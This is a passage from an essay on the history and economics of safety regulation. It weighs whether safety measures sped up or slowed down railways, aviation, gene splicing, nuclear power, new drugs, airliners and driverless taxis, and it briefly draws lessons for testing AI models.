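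| Total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

American coupling deaths fell by 55% between 1889 and 1901, compared with only 21% among British trainmen, whom the American law didn't cover. The new couplers therefore probably saved many lives. But more than half of the American fall had happened by 1895, well before the deadline. About a quarter of cars already had automatic couplers when the act passed, and if railways had kept adding them at the same pace, they would have finished in about 1911. Instead, automatic couplers were standard equipment soon after 1900. The law may have brought this forward by less than a decade, because new equipment often spreads faster once many companies have it. But Congress had been holding hearings since 1890, and the threat of a law may have led some railways to add couplers sooner.

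Deaths from other causes were 28% higher in 1901 than in 1889. Railways might have used their better equipment to take more risks, as the Munich taxi drivers did with anti-lock brakes. But 1895 was a depression year, unlike 1901, and Aldrich finds that safety on railways and in factories generally got worse in booms, when companies worked their equipment to the limit and hired many new people. The death rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

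### How much speed the railways gained

When a freight train with air brakes made a trial run across Nebraska, a newspaper named time saved and less damage to goods as the main advantages. The report, reproduced in History Nebraska's *Air Brakes*, did not mention brakemen. But in Congress, supporters of the law talked about lives and did not promise lower running costs.

The economic historian Albert Fishlow, whose work Usselman discusses, estimated what it would have cost to carry the traffic of 1910 with the equipment of 1870. He assumed that without air brakes and automatic couplers, trains would have run a third slower. Railways would then have paid about $114 million more in train crews' wages and $5 million more for extra cars, but would have saved $42 million on fuel. The net cost of about $77 million would have added 3% to the price of rail transport. The same method gives savings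 of $479 million from steel rails, $420 million from more powerful locomotives and $329 million from bigger freight cars.

The gain from speed was small because a freight car spent only about 16% of its time in a moving train. It spent the rest being loaded, unloaded or repaired, or waiting in a yard. Doubling the speed of every train would have reduced the number of cars needed by less than 10%. In most cases, train speed wasn't the main limit on delivery times, so better brakes couldn't make goods arrive much sooner.

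Fishlow considered a third a generous assumption, since trains in 1910 ran at about the same average speed as in 1890. Trains were much heavier by 1910, though, and might have had to slow down without the brakes, so the similar speeds don't prove that the brakes added nothing. According to the textbook on railway economics, running fast passenger trains or very heavy freight trains without air brakes would be "absolutely unsafe". But trains had begun to get heavier well before most freight cars had air brakes, and a railway could add brakemen when it added cars. Even if the true saving was four times Fishlow's estimate, it would be less than the saving from bigger freight cars.

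Usselman accepts that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but disputes the idea that railways delayed because they had reached the same conclusion. In their letters and trade journals, managers argued over whether faster freight trains would pay, and they did not yet understand the economic effects of air brakes. So the slow adoption of the freight brake is only weak evidence that the brake was a poor investment.

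### Signals that let more trains share a track

Signalling is better evidence for the good brakes argument. The textbook *Automatic Block Signals* defines a block as a length of track that trains may use only when a signal allows it. Normally, a second train waits until the first has left the block. Before block signals, railways tried to keep trains apart by time. On one main line in Massachusetts, the stationmaster held up fingers to show a passing driver how many minutes had gone by since the last train. The driver could not tell whether that train had stopped around the next bend.

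Block signals tell drivers whether the track ahead is clear, so trains can safely follow each other much more closely. An American observer estimated in 1879 that English lines with block signals safely moved fourteen trains for every one that a Massachusetts superintendent moved. At Cannon Street station in London, which handled about 650 trains a day, signalmen also used interlocking, a mechanism that prevents them from setting signals and switches in conflicting positions. A government inspector thought they could hardly have worked for an hour without an accident if they had not had it.

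These are contemporaries' judgments, and nobody compared similar lines with and without the equipment. But the reasoning is strong for crowded lines, where the alternative was to buy land and lay more track. On quiet American lines, the same system would have added signalmen's wages but little capacity, and most railways there did without it. Some British companies resisted too. In 1866 the Midland Railway formally protested against a government requirement to install interlocking before opening new lines.

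### Who gained from the equipment

Railways could fund profitable equipment. During the 1870s they spent over $80 million more on steel rails than iron ones would have cost, roughly what they spent on brakes and couplers twenty years later. By 1890, 80% of track was steel, though no law had required it. Automatic couplers mainly protected workers whose deaths cost the company little, and they became widespread only after a law required them.

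Freight brakes were useful to the railways as well as to their brakemen, but most companies didn't buy them until Congress acted, partly because each company's brakes were of little use until the others had them. In such cases, a law can leave every company better off by requiring equipment that few would have bought on their own.

Congress later tried making accidents more expensive. Under a 1908 law, a worker's death cost a railway about $2,000, where it had once cost perhaps $200. Aldrich reports that death rates among railway employees fell steadily after 1910. He attributes much of the decline to higher accident costs, though technology and the labour market were changing too.

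American railways have repeated the pattern more recently. Positive Train Control automatically stops a train that is about to collide or is going too fast. According to Fortune (2023), railways installed it only after Congress required it in 2008, following a collision in California that killed 25 people, and the work took 12 years and cost about $15 billion. Railways were more willing to adopt better dynamic brakes, which slow a train through its locomotives' motors. The National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling on Congress and Agencies to Improve Rail Safety* explains that these brakes helped railways run longer freight trains, which save fuel and labour but bring their own safety problems.

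Buchanan's example therefore holds for crowded lines, where signals let more trains run, but it is much weaker for freight brakes and couplers. He was talking mostly about voluntary standards, and the car builders had one for couplers by 1887. That standard established which type to buy, but in 1893 about three quarters of cars still didn't have a coupler of that type.

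## Have safety rules opened markets or closed them?

Most American railways put off buying freight brakes and automatic couplers until Congress forced them to with an act of 1893. In 1926, the leaders of the young American aviation industry asked Congress to regulate them, because they thought the public wouldn't trust aeroplanes otherwise. Safety rules seem to have opened markets in aviation and genetic engineering, but to have held them back in nuclear power and new medicines. All four cases mainly concern the permission route, where safety helps because someone would otherwise refuse permission.

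### The airlines that asked for rules

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, industry leaders had urged the government to act because they "believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential" without federal safety standards. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. He also had to foster air commerce and to set up and run airways, the marked routes that pilots followed.

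The industry's request is better evidence than a speech about brakes, because its members would have to obey the rules they were asking for. They may also have wanted licensing because it can drive out cheap and careless competitors, which helps established companies whether or not it reassures passengers. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the law's opponents included people who distrusted government interference and people who wanted to leave regulation to the states.

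An airline could comply with the first rules without cancelling a flight. William MacCracken, who had helped write the act, issued them on 31 December 1926 (FAA, *William P. MacCracken, Jr*). Aircraft that flew between states or abroad needed a licence, and so did their pilots and mechanics. Anyone who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on as before until 1 July while officials considered the application. The fine for not applying was $500.

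American aviation grew quickly after that, but it had other help. A 1925 law let the Post Office pay private airlines to carry mail, which gave them the prospect of a steady income. Western Air Express began flying mail in April 1926. On 23 May, three days after Coolidge signed the act, it started regular passenger service from Los Angeles to Salt Lake City, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). That was seven months before any federal rules existed, so this airline, at least, began carrying passengers without waiting for licences to reassure them.

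Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic makes the effect of the rules even harder to isolate. He landed in Paris in May 1927, after the deadline for licence applications but before temporary permission to fly without a licence expired. Any increase in ticket sales later that year might have come from trust in the new licences or from publicity about his flight. The rules also took effect in every state at the same time, so there is no unregulated part of the country to compare.

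The act also paid for equipment, at the expense of taxpayers rather than airlines. The Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch began operating its first airway beacon in December 1926, near Moline, Illinois, on the mail route from Chicago to Dallas. By January 1929 beacons lined the whole route across the continent, and by that June radio beacons marked a continuous course from Omaha to New York. These safety measures very probably did speed up air travel, because they helped pilots find their way at night and in poor visibility. But like the railways' block signals, they added capacity directly, regardless of what passengers thought of flying.

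The act as a whole probably helped the industry, but it's hard to say how much the licences contributed. In 1930 the large airlines were still competing for mail contracts, and smaller operators complained bitterly about losing them. This suggests that airlines could not yet survive on selling tickets to a reassured public alone.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and they usually put it into bacteria, which copy it. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The first gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species didn't already have. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can take up.

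In 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss under what conditions recombinant DNA research should continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms, and also relied on strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people.

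Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, and many scientists regard this as Asilomar's great success, since a narrow and voluntary pause may have spared them much stricter limits. But the public also learned from the pause that the experts were worried. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings. The city council then halted all recombinant DNA work in the city for three months and appointed a board of residents to study the risk.

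The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations in February 1977.

At first the Cambridge ordinance slowed research. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the historian Scheffler (2025) quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complaining that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow lab space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. The chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays in Cambridge, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

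The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. According to the trade publication PharmaVoice, Cambridge's boom is "directly linked" to the 1977 law because the law attracted scientists who went on to start companies. That explanation can't be quite right, because many of those scientists were already at Harvard and MIT and resented the law. Scheffler argues more convincingly that companies came to value the certainty the law gave them.

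Biogen, founded after a meeting in Geneva in 1978, was the first company to choose Cambridge. In January 1980 it was looking for a site for an American laboratory. One investor warned that Cambridge's biohazard committee would limit the company's work, and suggested several neighbouring cities. But Biogen's American scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge.

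Biogen's vice-president of finance then considered other cities. He had found nothing suitable in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden had raised concerns. In an internal document, he argued for Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", whereas the surrounding communities were still uncertain. Biogen's lawyer made the same case in public, citing "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge", as McKibben (1980) reported in *The Gene-Splicers Return*. The internal document is stronger evidence, because a company that wants a council's approval has reason to compliment the council in public. The document suggests that the universities drew Biogen to Cambridge and the settled rules removed a reason to go elsewhere.

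The rules were not in force at the time because the city had accidentally repealed them in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen sent a letter of inquiry. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Biogen officials reminded the city to reinstate them. A company that wanted as few rules as possible would have been unlikely to do this.

Biogen then negotiated a new version of the ordinance, which the council passed by eight votes to one in April 1981. The old ordinance dealt with research, and the new one also covered larger-scale production. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused a full annual review of its permit, because the city could then have shut the plant after the company had spent millions of dollars on it. The council settled for an annual inspection.

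A second company's search for a site allows a rough comparison between cities with and without rules. The Genetics Institute, founded by a Harvard biochemist, first tried Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. An alderman asked how scientists thought people in Somerville felt about the work if scientists themselves had found it frightening five years earlier. The city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, which also had no ordinance, and hundreds of people attended hearings. Boston eventually wrote rules much like Cambridge's, and the company opened a laboratory there, but the site had no room for manufacturing. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

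So the Genetics Institute lost time in the cities without rules, because their residents had not yet argued over recombinant DNA work. This doesn't show that rules save time where nobody objects, and Californian companies looked for such places. Genentech chose an industrial district in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville rather than Berkeley, and when Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them. In 1982 the New York Times attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California to looser regulation. The San Francisco area also became a major centre of biotechnology, so the industry could grow without an ordinance like Cambridge's.

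The certainty mattered most to the people who paid for buildings. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Venture capitalists preferred to pay for scientists rather than buildings, so companies needed construction loans from banks, which had to worry that neighbours might stop a project halfway. Lenders and landlords later asked Cambridge's biohazard committee for proof that a company had been through its process. From the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own.

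Some of that spread must have been a result of the industry's growth rather than a cause of it, since towns that hoped to attract the already booming industry copied the rules of the town that had it. The companies' enthusiasm was also limited, and in a 1990 survey two thirds of them worried that local regulation would be an obstacle.

The safety requirements contributed to the speed indirectly, by ending a dispute that could have started again at any time. Banks would presumably have been just as happy with a fixed rule that demanded very little, but the residents of East Cambridge would not have accepted one, and without their acceptance the rule would probably not have stayed fixed.

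### Nuclear power and the rules that kept changing

American nuclear power also had many opponents, but its rules never settled the argument. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) dates the change in regulation to around 1970, when requirements multiplied and reviews began to take longer. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission worked out how to comply.

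Before the ruling, the commission took an average of 14 months to review an application for a construction permit. Applications under review when the court ruled took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reactors also needed a licence to operate. That review took an average of 21 months before the ruling and 46 months for reactors waiting at the time. These operating licence reviews kept getting longer for the rest of the decade, which the new environmental paperwork alone can't explain.

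Regulatory staff issued 36 new guides to designing and building nuclear plants in 1973, and revised 30 in 1978. Benson warns that many of the early guides may have explained old rules rather than added new ones, so the count may exaggerate how much the rules changed. But the commission also applied its new criteria for emergency cooling to reactors that already had licences, so a utility could follow every rule in force when it began to build and still have to change its plans.

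Costs rose steeply over the same period. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and estimated that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers normally expect costs to fall as builders gain experience. Repeating a design did not prevent the increase. Costs rose for all four standard designs the study tracked, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

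They found that indirect costs made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs include engineering services, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, so 72% is not the share that safety rules caused, although the rules did contribute. A 1988 government cost database attributed the rise to a proliferation of rules and codes, redesign and rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the resulting low morale, but it did not measure how much each added.

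They estimate that safety requirements account for about one third of the increase from 1976 to 2017 in the direct cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. That direct cost made up only 3 to 4% of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987, so the share for a whole plant could be higher or lower than a third.

Even for the containment building, safety is hard to separate from everything else. A newer reactor design relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency and needs a much thicker steel shell. That change partly served safety, but Eash-Gates and colleagues counted it as research and development. Some of the waste, though, had little to do with safety. According to interviews from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools and materials, got in one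 another's way or had clashing schedules.

Safety requirements therefore probably added a good deal to the cost of nuclear power, but they were one cause among several. High interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand also led utilities to abandon plants. Regulation had tightened and costs had climbed well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which Thornhill uses as a warning, so the accident can't fully explain the later halt.

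Nuclear power is evidence against the idea that strict rules win over a suspicious public, because the licensing process gave opponents a formal way to object. Benson finds that reviews of operating licences took about 9% longer when a state government filed notably more documents (one standard deviation more). He also summarises an earlier study by Linda Cohen of hearings on construction permits. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, but hearings that included objections about accidents took 11 months longer than others.

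Cohen thought that regulators' own doubts about reactor safety, rather than obstruction by opponents, caused most of the delay, and she warned that speeding up the process might make plants more dangerous. Benson offers some support for that warning. Among reactors operating between 1984 and 2020, those whose operating licence had taken 1% longer to review reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents a month. He allowed for differences in technology, age and other conditions, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the longer reviews caused the difference. If they did, they made reactors safer but also delayed them.

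### Reactors that ran more and failed less

Defenders of the good brakes argument can reply that safety and output go together once a nuclear plant exists. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with the others, before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved, if anything. Fires, unplanned shutdowns, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found that the sales raised output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

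Hausman suggests profit explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it stands idle, and a safety problem can keep it idle for weeks. Under regulated prices, a utility could pass many of its costs on to customers, so it had less to lose. This is the setback route, and here the owner wants safety for selfish reasons.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that output rose. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*, so the dispute isn't entirely settled. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, found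 the rise in output again with additional years of data. The safest reading is that the sold reactors produced more power without any visible loss of safety.

Even on the more generous reading, this tests a change in how the owners earned their money, not a change in safety rules, because both groups of reactors had the same safety regulator throughout. Hausman stresses that the result probably depends on a regulator with the power to shut down a dangerous plant, since that threat makes carelessness expensive. She also notes that the owners' limited liability for a catastrophe gives them too little reason to prevent one, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. The result also concerns how well existing reactors were run, whereas the delays of the 1970s arose in getting permission to build new ones.

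### New medicines after 1962

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked. Congress was responding to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, almost all of them in Europe. The FDA's existing safety review had already kept the drug off the American market.

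Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that no company had sold before. American companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used trends in the drug market to project how many would have appeared without the law. His projection was close to the earlier average, so he attributed nearly all of the roughly 60% fall to the law.

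Peltzman's conclusion, like the one in his work on cars, depends on the projection. The 1950s had been an exceptional decade for antibiotics and psychiatric drugs, and companies may have used up the easy discoveries. Thalidomide could also have made them more careful even if Congress had done nothing. But the timing favours Peltzman. Introductions ran at 44 a year from 1959 to 1962 and then dropped immediately to 17, whereas a shortage of ideas would probably have reduced them more gradually.

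Britain offers a partial check, since British doctors drew on the same science and had seen much more of thalidomide. New drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973, while the FDA approved none, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation. From 1962 to 1975 the FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat, both late. A worldwide shortage of ideas can't explain this gap. But according to the same article, the supply of blood-pressure drugs came much closer to that of other countries after new managers in the responsible FDA division cleared its backlog. The 1962 law was still in force, so some of the delay must have come from how officials applied it.

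FDA review took about seven months on average in the late 1950s. By the early 1980s, approval took more than three times as long as it had twenty years before. American companies began to launch new drugs abroad first. They could not export drugs the FDA had not approved, so they built factories in other countries, much as Gilbert had taken his experiments to Porton Down.

In a tally of new drugs, a useless pill counts as much as a cure, and the law was meant to keep useless pills off the market. If most of the missing drugs didn't work, patients lost little. Peltzman considered this and concluded that patients lost far more from going without good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones.

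The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that approval holds drugs back but also sustains the confidence doctors and patients need before they will use a new one. Most of them can't judge a drug from their own experience, because some patients get better without treatment and others get worse despite a good one. If worthless drugs are sold alongside effective ones, a sensible doctor will be slow to try anything new.

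A safety review could delay and reduce drug releases yet speed up adoption of the drugs it approves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies launch 40 new drugs a year without a review and 24 of them work. Doctors know that each drug has only a 60% chance of working, so they wait five years for reports from colleagues before prescribing any of them. Now suppose that a review delays every drug by two years and approves 16, of which 15 work. Doctors trust the review and prescribe all 16 as soon as they are released. The 15 good drugs reach patients three years sooner than they would have without the review, but the other nine good drugs never reach them.

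Peltzman measured the number of releases, and Carpenter's argument is mainly about adoption, so both could be right. Whether trading releases for adoption was worthwhile depends on how long doctors would have waited to use new drugs without the 1962 law. They don't seem to have waited long in the 1950s, when doctors and the public respected the drug industry and it was launching new products at a record rate. The 1938 safety review may already have supplied most of the confidence the market needed. Carpenter's reply is therefore more persuasive as a defence of drug approval in general than of the requirements Congress added in 1962, unless thalidomide and the hostile headlines of the time were about to destroy that confidence and the new law saved it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to sales without the law.

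### What separates the four cases

The four industries differ in whether distrust was holding them back, whether companies could meet the rule when it arrived, and whether the requirements then kept growing.

| Case | Was distrust the main limit? | Could companies meet the rule at first? | Did requirements keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 1926 | Its leaders thought so, but income from mail mattered too | Yes, without stopping flights | Somewhat; flying schools needed licences from 1929 |
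| Gene splicing in Cambridge, 1977 | Yes, among neighbours and therefore lenders | Yes, except for P4 work | Little; the 1981 revision suited Biogen |
| Nuclear power, 1970s | Partly, along with costs and demand | Often only after redesign | Yes, even for licensed reactors |
| New drugs, 1962 | Apparently not before thalidomide | Yes, but slowly | Reviews lengthened for two decades |

Distrust seems to be necessary for a rule to speed things up by the permission route. If customers are already buying, as they were buying drugs in the 1950s, a new rule adds little confidence and can still cause delay. But distrust isn't enough. The rule also has to satisfy the people who object, or at least leave them without an easy way to reopen the question, as Cambridge's ordinance did and the licensing of nuclear reactors did not.

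Four famous cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. Another possible reason Cambridge differed from nuclear power is that gene splicing proved less dangerous than people had feared. As experience accumulated, most scientists stopped worrying, and the city had no reason to tighten its rules. The nuclear regulators' own staff, however, kept finding things they were unsure about. Rules may therefore stay stable partly through luck in how dangerous the technology turns out to be. A government that promised never to change its rules would be making a mistake if the danger proved greater than expected.

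AI companies can't count on that luck, because frontier labs release more capable models every few months, and a test that was adequate for one model may miss what the next can do. Adding tests takes away some of the predictability that Biogen wanted, but without new tests, approval soon stops being good evidence that a model is safe. Under Biogen's compromise with Cambridge, the company needed permission only once, but inspectors returned every year. That was easier to arrange for a vat of bacteria, because the bacteria would change little between inspections.

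## Who is slowed when a product fails dangerously?

The best evidence on whether safety work saves time by preventing setbacks comes from accidents it failed to prevent. For each accident, it matters whether it caused a longer delay than preventing it would have, and whether only the careless company was delayed. A company in a race has less to fear from a delay that its rivals share.

### The first jet airliner

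The British manufacturer de Havilland began with a long lead in jet airliners. Its Comet first flew in July 1949 and started carrying passengers for the state airline BOAC on 2 May 1952, when no other manufacturer had one in service.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, guessing at what to fix because they didn't know what had caused the crash. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

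Investigators then put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin, as happens on every flight. The cabin split within weeks, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly crack a part that could easily bear any one of them.

A few weeks of testing found the fault, but the redesigned Comet 4 didn't enter service until October 1958, four and a half years after the government grounded the earlier version. Even if de Havilland had needed an extra year before launch to strengthen the cabin, it would have lost far less time.

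De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue before the crashes, and a section of cabin had survived many more pressure cycles than the aircraft that later broke up. But engineers had already used the same section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which had stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a normal Comet. The company's safety testing therefore gave a misleading result.

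Boeing started building its own jet prototype soon after the Comet entered service. It spent $16 million on the project without a committed customer, and the prototype flew in July 1954, three months after the second crash. Pan American began flying the resulting airliner, the 707, on 26 October 1958, 22 days after the Comet 4 entered service. Boeing built more than 800 of them, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions.

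Boeing could read the findings of the British investigation without losing an aircraft of its own. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled American manufacturers privately admitting that the same thing would have happened to them if de Havilland hadn't gone first. The accidents slowed de Havilland and probably made its rivals' aircraft safer.

The crashes don't fully explain why de Havilland lost to Boeing. The 707 carried about twice as many passengers as the Comet 4, and Boeing had committed to a jet before either crash, so it might well have overtaken de Havilland anyway. Because of the accidents, though, de Havilland missed most of the six years in which it could have sold jets with hardly any competition.

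A regulator can sometimes restrict a product instead of stopping its use. After two Lockheed Electra airliners lost their wings in 1959 and 1960, the American aviation regulator let the others keep flying at lower speeds. Lockheed announced the cause within two months of the second crash, and the speed limits stayed in place for a little over nine months. Finding the cause cost $2.5 million and changing the aircraft cost $25 million.

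### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, its only large rival. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that burned much less fuel. By the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer, but in August 2011 it launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines, instead.

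The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing wanted regulators to certify the MAX as another version of the existing 737, so that airlines wouldn't have to put pilots through expensive training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

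The first Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, about 20 months later.

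| Boeing 737 MAX | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net orders | 774 | 662 | −136 | −529 | 375 | 561 | 883 |
| Deliveries | 74 | 256 | 57 | 27 | 245 | 374 | 387 |

Boeing delivered 84 aircraft in 2019 and 2020 combined, compared with the 512 it would have delivered at its 2018 pace. Some of the 2020 shortfall came from the pandemic, which emptied airliners from every manufacturer. The grounding is estimated to have cost about $20 billion directly and $60 billion indirectly.

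A grounding is also more expensive than an equally long delay before launch. Boeing kept building 42 aircraft a month until January 2020, so it had to store hundreds of jets it couldn't deliver and then modify each one. The changes were modest. The new software compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each warning, and pilots now train in a simulator for a failure. If Boeing had done this work before 2017, it might have had to give Southwest its discount and deliver the first aircraft some months later.

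Boeing delivered slightly more airliners than Airbus in 2018, 806 against 800, but fewer than half as many as Airbus in 2019. Airbus still gained less than one might expect, because it had already sold its A320s for years ahead, and an airline that cancelled a MAX would have had to join the back of a long queue. By 2023, annual orders for the MAX were higher than before the crashes. The lack of alternatives protected Boeing from much of the punishment. A software company could not count on the same protection, because its rivals can take on new customers within days.

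People study the Comet and the MAX because they crashed, so these cases can't show that prevention is always worthwhile. Other manufacturers have skipped precautions and had no accident, and nobody writes about the time they saved. A company deciding in advance has to multiply the cost of an accident by its probability, and it has to pay for many precautions without knowing which one will matter. But even a 1% risk of a $20 billion loss would have justified spending $200 million to remove it.

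### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Houston at its height. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, the taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

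Cruise met California DMV officials the day after the crash. According to the DMV's order, the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date. The reasons given in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) included the danger of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information.

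GM and Cruise hired a law firm to investigate. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, staff had played or tried to play the whole video, but connection problems kept officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody mentioned it. The lawyers cleared Cruise of deliberately hiding it but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", as quoted in EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

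Cruise would have lost almost nothing by describing the dragging at that first meeting. It might have lost its permit anyway, since the department also doubted that its cars could respond safely to an injured pedestrian, but it would have had more credibility when the suspension began. Instead, nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff, CarScoops reported.

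In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and didn't mention the crash. GM also had a financial reason to stop, because Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The crash didn't end Cruise directly, since the company was already returning to the road, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. But the crash kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road during months when its main competitor was growing quickly, and that growth helped make the market as competitive as GM said it was.

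Some officials wanted the whole industry to slow down. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney again urged the state's utilities commission to reverse its approval for unlimited robotaxi expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission did not, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, to expand in California.

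### Did caution make Waymo faster?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the best current example for supporters of the good brakes argument. It began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had driven just over 7 million miles without a human driver by December 2023. By June 2026 the total was 271 million.

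Waymo regularly publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. It reports that over those 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than people would have had driving the same distance in the same areas.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, also found that Waymo's cars were safer. They had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where there was little data.

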